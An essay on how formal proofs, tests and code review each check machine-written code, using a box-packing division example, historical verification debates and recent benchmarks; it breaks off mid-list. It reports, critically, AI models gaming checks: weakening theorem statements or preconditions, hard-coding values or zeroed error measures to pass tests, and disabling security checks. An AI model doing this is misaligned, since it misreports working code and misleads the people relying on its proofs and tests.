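# Formal verification and human review as complementary checks on machine-generated code

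## Specifications, proofs and code review

Formal verification means proving mathematically, in a form that a machine can check, that a program does what a written description requires. In code review, a person reads a program, or a change to one, and judges whether to accept it. Both practices are older than AI that writes software. Computer scientists worked out the logic of program proofs in the 1960s, and reviewing a colleague's changes has long been ordinary work at software companies.

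Machines now write a larger share of code. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed over 15,000 professional developers for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), asking about the code they had produced for work in the previous month. On average, they estimated that about 47% of it was written entirely by AI agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands on their own. The figure is rough because it relies on the developers' own estimates, given in broad bands. Someone still has to decide whether to accept all that code, and Pogorelec (2026), in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*, reported that teams feel the pressure on their reviews and worry about reliability.

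### From a request to a running program

Suppose a developer asks a language model for a function that works out how many full boxes of *b* items a shop can pack from a stock of *a* items. The intent is everything the developer wants the program to do, including requirements the developer never typed, such as returning an answer within a moment, leaving the stock records unchanged, and perhaps showing a clear error message for a box size of zero. A prompt in English leaves most of this open, so the model has to guess, as the essay *The Specification Spectrum* points out.

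A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the program must do. Its precondition fixes which inputs it covers, and its postcondition fixes what must be true of the result. The shop needs whole-number division, and the contract for that fits on one line. Here it is in ordinary notation, after the version that Filliâtre, in *Euclidean division*, wrote for the verification tool Why3:

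> requires 0 ≤ a and 0 < b; ensures result × b + r = a for some r with 0 ≤ r < b

With 17 items and boxes of 5, the result must be 3, with *r* = 2 items left over. An answer of 2 would leave 7 items, enough for another box, and an answer of 4 would need 20. When *b* is zero, the contract allows the function to do anything. According to the tutorial for Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, whoever calls the function must make sure the precondition is true, and whoever writes the function may assume the precondition but must then make sure the postcondition holds.

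The simplest source code repeatedly subtracts *b* from the stock and counts the subtractions. It starts with a count *q* = 0 and a remainder *r* = *a*. While *r* is at least *b*, it adds one to *q* and subtracts *b* from *r*; then it returns *q*. The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and stays true after every pass. The invariant here is q × b + r = a, with r ≥ 0. At the start, this is 0 × b + a = a. Each pass preserves it because (q + 1) × b + (r − b) equals q × b + r, and *r* cannot go negative because the loop subtracts only when *r* is at least *b*. When the loop stops, *r* is less than *b*, which, together with the invariant, gives the postcondition. The loop stops because *r* shrinks on every pass and cannot fall below zero.

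In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Hoare introduced the notation P {Q} R, which means that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. He demonstrated it on this division program. His theorem requires only that the numbers be non-negative, so it covers a divisor of zero, for which the program subtracts zero for ever. The theorem is still true because the notation applies only to runs that finish. Filliâtre rules out this case by requiring a positive divisor, and also proves that the program terminates.

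Last, a compiler translates the source code into the instructions that the processor runs. The proof above was about numbers of unlimited size, but a processor's numbers have a largest value. Hoare listed three things a machine might do when a result is too big: produce no result, return the largest number it can represent, or wrap round to the bottom of the range. He warned that the proved properties may fail on a machine that doesn't satisfy the chosen axioms. A proof applies to a formal model, which is a mathematical description of a program or machine. Anything assumed to be correct without proof belongs to the trusted base. This includes the proof checker and the hardware, and usually also the compiler and the runtime, the support code that a program needs while it runs. The Dafny compiler, for example, leaves the specifications out of the executable and can emit code for Java, Go and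 several other platforms. Anyone who runs the result relies on both that compiler and the target language's tools.

| Step | What examines it | What that check takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to specification | A person reading the specification or trying examples against it | That the person has understood the formula |
| Specification to source code | A formal proof | The specification and the trusted base |
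| Source code to running program | Tests and fuzzing, which run the program; in a few projects, a proof about the compiler | That untried inputs behave like the tried ones; for the proof, the hardware |
| Intent to source code, directly | Code review | The reader's attention and knowledge of the purpose |

### How the tools check a proof

A formal proof is a derivation showing that code, or a formal model of it, meets a specification. It is written so that a program, called a proof checker, can check it. Common tools build their proof checkers in two different ways.

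Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are proof assistants. The user states a theorem, for example that the division function meets its contract for all *a* and *b*, and then writes tactics, which are commands such as "argue by induction" or "simplify". According to the Rocq manual, the tactics gradually build a proof term, a formal object whose type corresponds to the theorem. A core program, the kernel, then checks that the term has that type. Even elaborate, buggy tactics don't put the result at risk, because the kernel rejects a faulty term wherever it came from. This design follows the de Bruijn criterion, which is to keep the part that everybody must trust small and separate. Rocq's kernel is still about 41,000 lines of code, according to Jang, Gaulin and colleagues.

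Dafny and Verus automate most of the proof. Dafny has its own language, while Verus works on Rust programs. In both, the programmer writes the contract next to the code, using the keywords `requires` and `ensures`. The verifier turns the code and contract into logical formulas, called proof obligations, and passes them to Z3, an automatic theorem prover of a type called an SMT solver. For the division loop, the programmer supplies the invariant and Z3 must prove the steps given above: the invariant holds at the start, each pass preserves it, and it yields the postcondition when the loop exits.

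*LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) lists the help that larger programs still need from the developer: invariants, lemmas, intermediate assertions, and a proof organised so that the solver can handle it. When verification fails, either the code violates the contract or the solver has missed a proof that exists, and the Dafny tutorial notes that it can be difficult to tell which. In ordinary use, no small kernel checks the solver's work, so the trusted base includes both the verifier's translation and the solver. The Lean project's stated goal is to combine a small kernel with the convenience of solver-style automation, so the division between the two families is not absolute.

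### What a language model may write without anyone trusting it

A proof checker's result does not depend on who wrote the proof, so a language model can write one by trial and error, and a bad attempt wastes only time. The essay *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes an AI agent that wrote a 7,800-line Rocq proof about a step of a compiler in roughly 96 hours. The agent compiled a draft, read the errors and tried again, sometimes for many hours unattended. Its human supervisor pointed it to the next obligation and explained the reasoning where it got stuck, but wrote none of the proof.

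The Lean manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in its "malicious" category, alongside code that exploits bugs or sets out to mislead. One simple trap is `sorry`, a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof through as an assumption. A command that lists a theorem's axioms reveals it. For high-risk cases, the manual recommends that the person who sets the task write the theorem statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool named comparator then checks that the submitted proof has exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel, or several independently written kernels in the strictest mode. The manual also lists what users must still trust, including that the logic is sound, the sandbox is secure and the trusted file contains no human error.

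That file has to come from someone who knows what the proof is for, because the checker only compares code with a specification and can't tell whether the specification matches what was intended. For example, a model that has trouble with the division proof could add the condition *a* < *b* to the precondition. The function could then return 0 every time and the proof would still go through, since a stock smaller than one box fills zero boxes, but the function would be of no use to the shop.

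*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* lists silently weakening theorem statements among the faults of current models. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026), an experience report on finishing a large Rocq development with AI, describes guarding against preconditions that grow stronger until the proof becomes easy. The project team focused its review on definitions, assumptions and theorem statements, and left much of the mechanical proof work to the model.

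A faithful specification allows the behaviour the user intended and excludes the rest. The Dafny tutorial gives an example of one that falls short. For a function that should compute the absolute value of *x*, it first requires only that the result be at least zero, which a function that always returns 0 satisfies. Adding that the result must equal *x* or −*x* rules out that function. A vacuous proof is valid but establishes nothing useful, because its assumptions cannot hold or its conclusion is trivial. For example, no input satisfies a contract that requires both 0 < *b* and *b* < 0, so every program meets it. *P$^{3}$* (2026), a paper on generating verified code, calls the resulting danger misplaced trust and leaves responsibility for the specification with the users who write it.

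*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) presents a workflow designed around the same limit. The human makes a request in English, and an agent returns the implementation, the specification, the proof, a set of tests and a certificate meant to make the proved statement easier to review. Reviewing that statement is the only duty the paper reserves for the human. The workflow also includes a recorded interview with the human, whose answers serve as the reference for what the specification should require.

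### Tests and fuzzing

A test runs the program and checks its output. A unit test of the division function might check that 17 and 5 give 3. Two 64-bit inputs allow more than 10³⁸ combinations, so any set of tests covers only a sample. Hoare wrote in 1969 that programmers usually try a reasonable variety of cases, fix what fails, and then believe that the program will always work. A proof covers every input that satisfies the precondition.

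Property-based testing samples more inputs. The programmer states a general rule, such as x + y = y + x, and a library checks it on hundreds of random inputs. Fuzzing runs a program on very many generated inputs, often malformed ones, to make it fail. In the Cambridge lecture *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, Khachaturov (2026) advises against deploying any AI-written parser (the part of a program that decodes its input) without fuzzing it first.

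Tests have the advantage of running the real program on a real compiler and processor, which most proofs assume work correctly. But a badly chosen property weakens a test just as it weakens a proof. *The Specification Spectrum* gives an example of a property test for sorting that checks that each element of the output is no larger than the next. A function that always returned an empty list would pass.

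A human or machine author who can see the tests may write code just to pass them. Evaluators therefore withhold some tests, called hidden tests.

### What a code reviewer judges

Google's guide for its engineers lists design, functionality, complexity and tests among the things reviewers should look at. Its chapter *What to look for in a code review* puts overall design first. For functionality, reviewers should judge separately whether the change does what the developer intended and whether that intention is good for the people who will use the code. *Critique*, a chapter by Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs on Google's reviewing tool, gives the main goal of review as keeping the code base readable and maintainable.

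Much of code review is judging how a program does its job: its algorithm, data structures, dependencies and side effects. For example, the division program uses repeated subtraction, which Hoare called "trivial but inefficient". To divide a stock of 10¹⁸ items into boxes of one, the loop needs 10¹⁸ passes, which would take about 32 years at a billion passes a second. The proof of its correctness still holds, but a reviewer would ask why the code does not use the processor's division instruction.

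Reviewers can also look for special-casing, where code recognises particular inputs, perhaps the ones in the visible tests, and returns stored answers for them. Side effects also need checking. These are anything a function does besides returning its result, such as overwriting a stock record or sending data over a network. Khachaturov tells reviewers of AI-written code to check that each dependency, or outside package, really exists, since attackers publish malicious packages under names that models tend to invent. Khachaturov also tells them to look for security checks that the model has disabled to get a test to pass. Reviewers can also consider how much running time, memory and money the code uses, and whether the next developer will be able to understand it and change it safely.

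A specification can cover some of these concerns. For example, Dafny lets a programmer declare which parts of memory a method may read or write, and has a notation for proving that loops end. According to Khachaturov, others, such as performance, usability and security against unknown attacks, are difficult or impossible to formalise.

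## What a proof and a reading of the code can each establish in principle

A finished proof establishes a statement with a fixed form. Let P be the set of inputs that meet the precondition, let p(x) be the result that the formal model of the program gives for an input x, and let S(x) be the set of results that the specification admits for that input. The theorem is:

> for every x in P, p(x) is in S(x)

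In the division example, S(17, 5) contains only the number 3. The shop wants a different statement to be true. D is the set of inputs the program will receive in use, and r(x) is what the program actually does on input x. I(x) is the set of results that would meet the shop's needs, including unwritten ones. The shop wants r(x) to be in I(x) for every x in D. A "result" here includes everything the shop cares about, such as the time taken and any change to the stock records, as well as the number returned. If a specification doesn't mention running time, a program can meet it however long it takes to run.

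Three conditions together carry the theorem over to what the shop wants:

- Every input that will occur meets the precondition (D lies within P).
- For each of those inputs, every result that the specification admits would suit the user (S(x) lies within I(x)).
- On those inputs, the running program behaves like the formal model (r(x) = p(x)).

To see why, take any input x that will occur. It is in P, so the theorem applies and p(x) is in S(x). Everything in S(x) is also in I(x), so p(x) is in I(x). The running program does the same as the model, so r(x) is in I(x) too. If one of the conditions fails, the program may still do what the user wants, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

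### How each condition can fail

A proof does not cover inputs that fall outside its precondition. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, describes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) an AI agent that rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The agent proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, provided that the data is smaller than one gigabyte. A two-gigabyte backup may well come back intact, but the proof does not guarantee it.

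In the extreme case, P is empty and the proof is vacuous. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers gave an AI tool that translates mathematics into Lean a deliberately false claim, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The tool declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so Lean accepts a proof of the false claim.

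The specification may allow results that the user would reject. W. D. Maurer, a verification researcher, predicted this kind of fault in a letter printed in Communications of the ACM's *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). His example was a payment program, proved correct, that sends somebody a cheque for $0.00 because its specification didn't rule that out. The zlib theorem has a similar gap, since two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The project therefore still needed the library's existing tests, which the agent's version passed. The opposite mistake, a specification stricter than the user needs, does less harm. It may rule out good programs or be impossible to meet, but any program that meets it will suit the user.

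Finally, the formal model may not match the program. Tolmach and Klaus report that when a benchmark team asked Claude to model Etcd, a database whose servers stay in agreement through a protocol called Raft, Claude returned more or less the specification printed in the appendix of the original Raft paper. The specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. The AI's model of another system, ZooKeeper, kept out-of-date votes that the real code overwrites. A theorem could be true of either model and still not hold for the software. A compiler bug or a hardware fault can also make the running program behave differently from the model.

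No proof can settle whether D lies within P or S(x) within I(x), because nobody has written D and I in a formal language. If somebody did, we would still have to ask whether the formal version of I matches what the user wants. Proofs can do more to show that the model matches the running program, for example by covering the compiler, but they can't cover the physical machine.

A code reviewer tries to establish I(x) directly from the program by reasoning informally about why the code gives results that suit its purpose. In principle, this can reveal any kind of fault, including faults that no specification covers. But nothing checks the reviewer's reasoning, so a forgotten case may go unnoticed, whereas a proof checker would reject a formal proof with a missing case. The reviewer may also misunderstand what the user wants.

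### A sorting function under both checks

Suppose the specification of a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order. For the input 3, 1, 2, it allows 1, 2, 3, but also the list 7, 8 and the empty list. *claimcheck* (2026), a paper on checking specifications, points out that the function that always returns an empty list, which passed the property test described earlier, therefore has a valid proof too. If the specification also requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, it allows only one of the six rearrangements of 3, 1, 2. For plain numbers, S(x) then has exactly one member, so a function that returns the wrong list cannot meet the specification.

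That determines the returned value for plain numbers, but it may not for records. Suppose a shop sorts five orders by day, three from Monday and two from Tuesday. The Monday orders can come in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 sequences and the Tuesday orders in 2, so the specification allows 6 × 2 = 12 different outputs. If the staff expect orders from the same day to stay in the sequence they arrived, 11 of the 12 are wrong.

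Running time is open too. Maurer's letter contains an 11-line program that sorts 100 numbers. It looks at two neighbours, at positions I and I + 1, starting at the left. If they are in order, it moves one place to the right. If not, it swaps them and moves one place back. Because I wanders up and down, it isn't obvious that the program ever stops, and a fellow expert had failed to prove it. Maurer found the answer while driving home. Let U be the number of pairs, anywhere in the list, that are out of order. The quantity 2U − I + 99 can't be negative, and it falls on every pass:

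- With no swap, I rises by 1, so the quantity falls by 1.
- With a swap and a step back, 2U falls by 2 and I falls by 1, so the quantity again falls by 1.
- With a swap at the far left, where there is no room to step back, the program moves right instead and the quantity falls by 3.

In a list of 100 numbers, at most 4,950 pairs can be out of order, so the quantity starts no higher than 9,998 and the program makes at most 9,999 passes. For a million numbers, the same reasoning gives a limit of about a trillion passes, which would take about 17 minutes at a billion passes a second. A list in reverse order comes close to that limit. Merge sort, a standard method that meets the same specification as this program, needs only about 20 million comparisons.

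Maurer's program also overwrites the list it sorts, which destroys the original sequence of the orders even if another part of the shop's software needs it. A postcondition about the sorted result doesn't forbid this. The meaning of "ascending" can also be wrong. If the software stores order numbers as text, 10 comes before 9.

A reader who knows what the list is for could raise any of these points. The developer could then add most of them to the specification, for instance by requiring that records with equal keys keep their order and that the original list stay unchanged. But somebody has to think of them first, and reading a particular program is a good way to do that.

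Code can pass its checks while using the wrong method. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), researchers asked AI agents to write a fluid-dynamics program. Such programs normally divide space into a grid and solve the equations on it. One 134-line submission had no grid. It evaluated exact solutions printed in the task description and hard-coded one of the error measures to zero. The automatic tests gave it full marks, and the researchers found the problem when they inspected the work. A proof limited to the graded cases would have missed it too.

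Proof does better than reading on boundary errors. Suppose a language model adapts Maurer's program to lists of any length by writing *n* wherever the original has 100. The new version is correct for every list of two or more items. Given a list of one item, it first compares position 1 with position 2, which doesn't exist. It then moves right and checks whether it is at position 1. Because it is already past that position, it continues through whatever lies beyond the list until something crashes. A reader can easily miss this because every line looks right, the original was right, and people checking code by hand tend to picture a list of several items.

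A verifier can't skip the case. It has to prove that every position the program reads lies inside the list, which requires I + 1 ≤ n when the loop begins with I = 1. That holds only if n is at least 2, which the precondition doesn't guarantee, so the proof fails at that line. Returning lists of zero or one item at once fixes the fault and lets the proof succeed. Adding "n is at least 2" to the precondition also lets the proof succeed, but it leaves the fault in place for any shop that has a day with one order.

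### The arguments of 1979 and 1988

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that program verification was bound to fail. They said mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which the author explains it to colleagues, referees read it, and other people restate, generalise and use it. This process exposes errors, though sometimes slowly. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. In their view, proofs about programs are so long and dull that nobody would check them this way, and people could only take them on faith.

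Maurer replied that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces, either; people trust the compiler. I think this answer has held up well for the proofs themselves. Many people can examine and use the same proof checker, and every proof it accepts benefits from that scrutiny. De Moura told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that Lean users can also export a proof to other checkers, two of which have themselves been verified. De Millo and colleagues also predicted that no verifier would ever return "VERIFIED" for a real-life program, but researchers have since verified an operating system kernel and a C compiler.

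Another of their objections still stands. Getting from a user's informal requirement to a formal program must involve an informal step somewhere. Maurer accepted this. He distinguished two kinds of correctness, whether the program satisfies its specification and whether the specification is what the users wanted, and said that only the first can be proved. He added that in practice specifications usually contain more faults than programs. Richard Hill, who worked on software for statistics and econometrics, wrote in the same set of letters that users find such faults very quickly but that the repairs are often extremely expensive.

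Both sides agreed that nobody can prove that S(x) lies within I(x), but they disagreed about what follows. Maurer concluded that a developer needs both steps, which seems right, since a program can fail to meet even a perfect specification. De Millo and colleagues answered that the only real attraction of proofs was the hope of perfection. They argued that anyone who gave up that hope had to show that proofs find faults at least as well as casual testing, and they saw no objective evidence of this. Their demand was fair, and logic alone can't meet it. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, Hoare himself wrote in 1995 that the world did not suffer much from the problems his research had set out to solve.

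Leslie Lamport, another correspondent, compared a program that nobody has shown to be correct to a mathematical conjecture. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he granted that De Millo and colleagues had made some excellent observations, but he complained that they had offered a choice between engineering without any verification and a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held.

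The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that no proof can guarantee how a program will perform on a computer. In his view, people can prove things about an algorithm by deduction alone because it is a logical structure, but a running program is part of a physical process, and people learn about physical processes from experience, which never gives certainty.

Ten verification researchers replied in Communications of the ACM's *Editorial Process Verification* that nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer pointed to Hoare, who wrote in 1969 that deduction from a program's text could in principle reveal all the consequences of running it "in any given environment". Some later quotations dropped those last four words. Barwise noted in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* that even this phrase is ambiguous, because "environment"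 can mean a program's real surroundings or a mathematical description of them.

Barwise, a logician, thought both sides were confusing a model with the thing it describes. A theorem is about the model, and it applies to the computer to the extent that the model fits. Engineers rely on mathematics in this way all the time. Bevier, Smith and Young, who also criticised Fetzer, observed that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that dismissing the connection would mean dismissing physical science. Fetzer's point is correct, but it applies equally to calculations about bridges and to code review, since a reviewer also reasons about an idealised machine. Fetzer objected to pursuing verification in the belief that it could guarantee performance, but he denied that he thought it useless.

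Barwise was more worried about users and surroundings. Many faults arise because the designers did not foresee a situation in which the program would have to work, or a way somebody would use it. In the terms used above, D is larger than P, or I(x) differs from what the designers had supposed. He thought a good model of a computer was easy to build compared with a good model of a person using one.

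### Whether a proof makes it unnecessary to read the code

AI has revived the dispute by making proofs cheap. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that verification stayed rare because it cost too much, and that language models are removing this obstacle, since a proof checker rejects any invalid proof they write. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and he expects that eventually nobody will need to look at AI-generated code, just as nobody looks at a compiler's output. According to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, people at StrongDM, a security software company, already neither write nor review code. They write specifications and choose test scenarios, and the company relies on tests instead of proofs.

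Maurer used the comparison with compilers in 1979 to explain why people need not read proofs. Kleppmann extends it to programs, where it is weaker. A compiler starts from source code that already specifies the algorithm. If the source divides by repeated subtraction, the compiler will normally keep that algorithm, and anyone can find it by reading the source. A model that starts from the contract for division may use any algorithm, and reading the contract will not reveal which one it used.

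Kleppmann concedes that the difficulty will move to the specification, and asks how anyone will know that the proved properties are the ones they cared about. He answers that writing a specification is much easier than writing a proof. That is surely true, but the relevant comparison is between writing a specification and reading the code. If people stop reading the code, the specification has to cover everything a reader would have looked for, and it can grow long. Joshua Turner, another correspondent in the 1979 letters, argued that a full specification of a real system would be about as large as the program and as prone to errors. De Millo and colleagues mentioned the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 rates of pay.

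De Moura's partial solution is to use a simple, slow program as the specification. A person and an AI write a version that is obviously correct, and the AI then writes a fast version and proves that the two are equivalent. For sorting, the simple version could try every rearrangement of the list until it finds one in ascending order, which a person can read in a moment. This method works well where a short, obvious version exists, but the fast program must also reproduce any behavior of the simple one that nobody chose, such as the order in which it puts tied records.

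De Moura argues more broadly that proofs cannot be gamed as tests can, because a proof covers every input. He discusses an AI-written C compiler that contains hard-coded values to satisfy its test suite, and argues that a sufficiently adversarial system could fit itself to any fixed set of tests. He is right about proofs as long as the theorem stays fixed, but a model that can change the theorem can still make its task easier. The one-gigabyte limit in the zlib proof arose this way, when the AI chose a bound that was sufficient to finish the proof. De Moura calls the limit an artefact that a human engineer would likely have removed. It is harmless and openly stated in the theorem, but only a person who reads the theorem statement will notice it.

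De Moura also says that proving exposes wrong assumptions, because they become steps that nobody can prove. The one-item list above is an example. This works when an assumption in the code conflicts with the specification. If the specification contains the same wrong assumption, the proof succeeds. In his example of an encryption library, the code branches on the secret key, so its running time leaks information, and neither tests nor reviewers notice. A proof attempt would expose the leak, but only if the specification required that running time not depend on the key and the formal model represented time.

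Tolmach and Klaus, who work at the company Runtime Verification, accept that AI-written proofs are very good at finding bugs. In their view, a proof checker does not settle whether the model represents the code or whether the specification expresses what people want. They treat the first question as an engineering problem. A fixed, mechanical translator can produce the model, and fixing an error in one of its rules corrects every translation that used the rule. A method that takes less work is to run the model and the original program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. Neither method helps with the second question. When an AI also writes the specification, it may weaken the statement rather than find the bug, at least if its training rewarded finished proofs.

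Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, divides the work similarly, arguing that proofs need no outside review but definitions, formal models and provers do. He wants people to name the verified properties instead of calling software "formally verified". People could once assume, he argues, that a verified compiler had meaningful theorems behind it, because experts had staked their reputations on the work and others had reviewed it and built on it. He guesses that AI has increased the volume of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, too much for reputation and review to keep up with.

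People still have to read and discuss what has been proved, even though De Millo and colleagues were wrong that they must read the proofs themselves, and that social process can be overwhelmed. Keles also thinks that some software has no single standard of correctness to formalise, especially near the user interface, where taste matters. De Millo and colleagues cited an estimate that interfaces and error messages make up more than half of a real system.

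Kleppmann's prediction therefore seems to me right for some code but wrong as a general rule. For a compression routine with a short, complete specification, it may be reasonable to read the specification carefully and skip the program. For a booking system, most of what the users want will never be in the specification. De Millo and colleagues also warned that designers who believe a structure can't fail tend to remove its safeguards, so that when it does fail, it fails badly. They called this the Titanic effect, and their warning still applies. Their example was Euclid, a programming language whose designers made no special provision for handling errors because they expected every program in it to be verified.

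### When a second check helps

A second check helps only to the extent that it catches faults the first one misses. The share of faults that survives both checks is the share the first misses multiplied by the share of those that the second also misses. As an invented example, suppose that a proof and its specification miss 15% of faults, and that a reviewer misses 40% of the remainder. Then 0.15 × 0.40 = 6% of faults survive. If the specification and the review instead rest on the same misunderstanding of the user's request, the reviewer might miss 90% of the remainder. Then 0.15 × 0.90 = 13.5% survive, only slightly fewer than the 15% that would survive without the review.

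A reviewer's overall record can be a poor guide to what review adds to a proof. If 850 of 1,000 faults are departures from the specification and the other 150 are errors in the specification itself, the proof exposes all of the 850 and none of the 150. What review adds then depends on how many of those 150 the reviewer catches, which the overall record may not show.

| | Misses among the 850 code faults | Misses among the 150 specification faults | Overall miss rate | Faults that survive proof and review |
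|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who knows the purpose well but reads code carelessly | 595 (70%) | 15 (10%) | 61% | 15 (1.5%) |
| Reviewer who reads code closely but misunderstands the purpose | 85 (10%) | 135 (90%) | 22% | 135 (13.5%) |

Without a proof, the careful reader is far better than the other reviewer, but after a proof, the other reviewer leaves only a ninth as many faults as the careful reader. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) develops the general theory and finds that the benefit of combining methods depends on how effective they are and how far they depend on each other.

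Checking a program against its specification by proof will expose a slip in the code even when one person wrote both, but it won't expose a misunderstanding that went into both. De Millo and colleagues were therefore partly right when they wrote in 1979 that showing the two consistent has value only if people derived them independently.

When one language model writes the code, the specification and the review, a single misreading can affect all three. Suppose a shop asks how many boxes it needs for 17 items, with five to a box. The answer is 4, because the last two items need a box as well. A model might misread this as asking for the number of *full* boxes. It then writes a contract for whole-number division and code that returns 3, and proves that they match. If asked to review the code, it compares the code with the same misreading and approves it. Any tests it writes will also check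 for 3, so the code passes the proof, the review and the tests but leaves two items without a box.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes this as a common-mode failure, an engineering term for several safeguards failing from one cause. Review by a second agent helps only if that agent does not pick up the first one's interpretation, for example by reading its explanation or tests. If both agents run on the same model, they also share training data and are likely to resolve an ambiguous request the same way. A human reviewer can also lose independence by reading the model's summary before thinking about the request.

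There is some evidence that this happens in practice. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined engineering simulations that AI agents got wrong despite checking their own work. In 71 of the self-checking failures (28.5%), the code and the calculation used to check it shared an error or an untested assumption. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found no model that reliably reviewed its own code or anyone else's. Lenient models accepted most wrong code, and strict ones rejected about half of the correct code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) showed models a requirement together with a faulty program, and some of the specifications they wrote followed the program's mistake.

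Switching to another company's model may help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from three companies on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly correlated, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The number itself may not carry over to code review, because forecasting is a different task from programming and some of these models are now old.

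A different kind of check is more promising. *Claimcheck* uses one model to put a specification into plain English without seeing the original request, so the request can't influence its description. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports on a system that wrote specifications for 188 programming problems. A language model acting as judge approved seven wrong specifications, and running them against generated inputs exposed two of the seven, though this is a small sample. For the boxes, one example would have been enough if someone at the shop had written down beforehand that 17 items need 4 boxes.

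## Benchmarks of machine-written specifications

A count of accepted proofs shows how often a language model satisfied the proof checker, but not whether anybody needed the theorems it proved. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, separate three questions that such a count runs together:

- Did the proof checker accept the program?
- Does the postcondition refer to the specification? In their set-up, one file holds the specification, written as named conditions called predicates, and another holds the program. A program passes if at least one of its `ensures` clauses names a predicate or function from the specification file.
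- Does the specification capture what the user required?

Their example is a function that should return the largest number in a list. In one faulty version, the specification file defines the right condition, but the program has no `ensures` clause, so Dafny accepts it without proving anything about the result. In another, the `ensures` clause uses a predicate called `MaxCorrect`, which requires only that the result be at least zero. Dafny accepts this version even though it returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7]. Because the program refers to the specification, only the third question reveals the fault. The predicate should have required that the result occur in the list and that no element be larger. The first requirement rules out 0 and the second rules out 5 and 3, which leaves 7.

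### Proofs that passed and programs that failed

Vempaty and colleagues reran a published pipeline in which a model writes Dafny code and a compiler translates it into Python. They had Claude Opus 4.7 attempt each of the 164 short programming tasks in HumanEval ten times. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 samples, but only 1.9% of the accepted samples had a postcondition that named a predicate or function from the specification. On two other sets of Python tasks, that share was 2.7% and 2.3%.

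These numbers need careful interpretation because the pipeline's prompt had no instruction to write postconditions. Its worked example has none and relies instead on test expectations that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. The model copied that pattern. A missing reference to the other file also does not make a proof vacuous. The postcondition `r == 2*x` correctly specifies a doubling function but fails this check because it names nothing from the other file, while a predicate defined as "true" passes. The share of accepted HumanEval samples with no postcondition at all, 94.7%, is more informative. Dafny had still proved that those programs terminate and stay within array bounds, but not that their answers were right.

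The same team's pipeline is stricter. It rejects any component whose postconditions don't refer to the specification, and its Rust version verifies every component. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified samples (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one set of Rust tasks, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on another. The failures could be due to weak specifications, errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, errors in the code that passes data to the program, errors in the tests, or programs running out of time or memory. Vempaty and colleagues do not say which was most common.

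Verified programs can still fail tests by running out of time or memory. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent competition problems with ready-made Dafny specifications. The agent produced 127 verified programs for the easy and medium problems. When the team compiled these to Python and ran the competition's own tests, 38 passed, 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. Most of the specifications set no limit on running time, so the agent could choose slow methods that were easier to verify, and Dafny's translation to Python slowed the programs further.

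Vempaty and colleagues also measured this more directly. In the larger Rust set, 1,316 verified samples passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them also passed a full set of checks that includes two on the specification itself. The other 781 had working code and a valid proof, so in most cases the problem was probably the specification.

### Running a postcondition as a test

The checks on the specification build on an idea from *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an early benchmark of 189 Lean tasks. Each task comes with right and wrong outputs, and the postcondition must accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. One task is to remove the element at position 2, counting from zero, from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. The right answer is [1, 2, 4, 5], and the postcondition has three parts: the list is one element shorter, elements before the position are unchanged, and later ones move one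 place left. The wrong outputs [1, 2, 4], [2, 2, 4, 5] and [1, 2, 4, 4] each violate exactly one part. If a model leaves a part out, its postcondition will accept the corresponding wrong output. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and correct specifications for 52.3%.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, applied this on a larger scale, to 1,006 problems from the programming sites LeetCode and Codeforces, with specifications in Verus. Their procedure has four steps:

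1. They collect right outputs by running a reference program on generated inputs. The sites' judges have accepted this program, and Verus has verified it.
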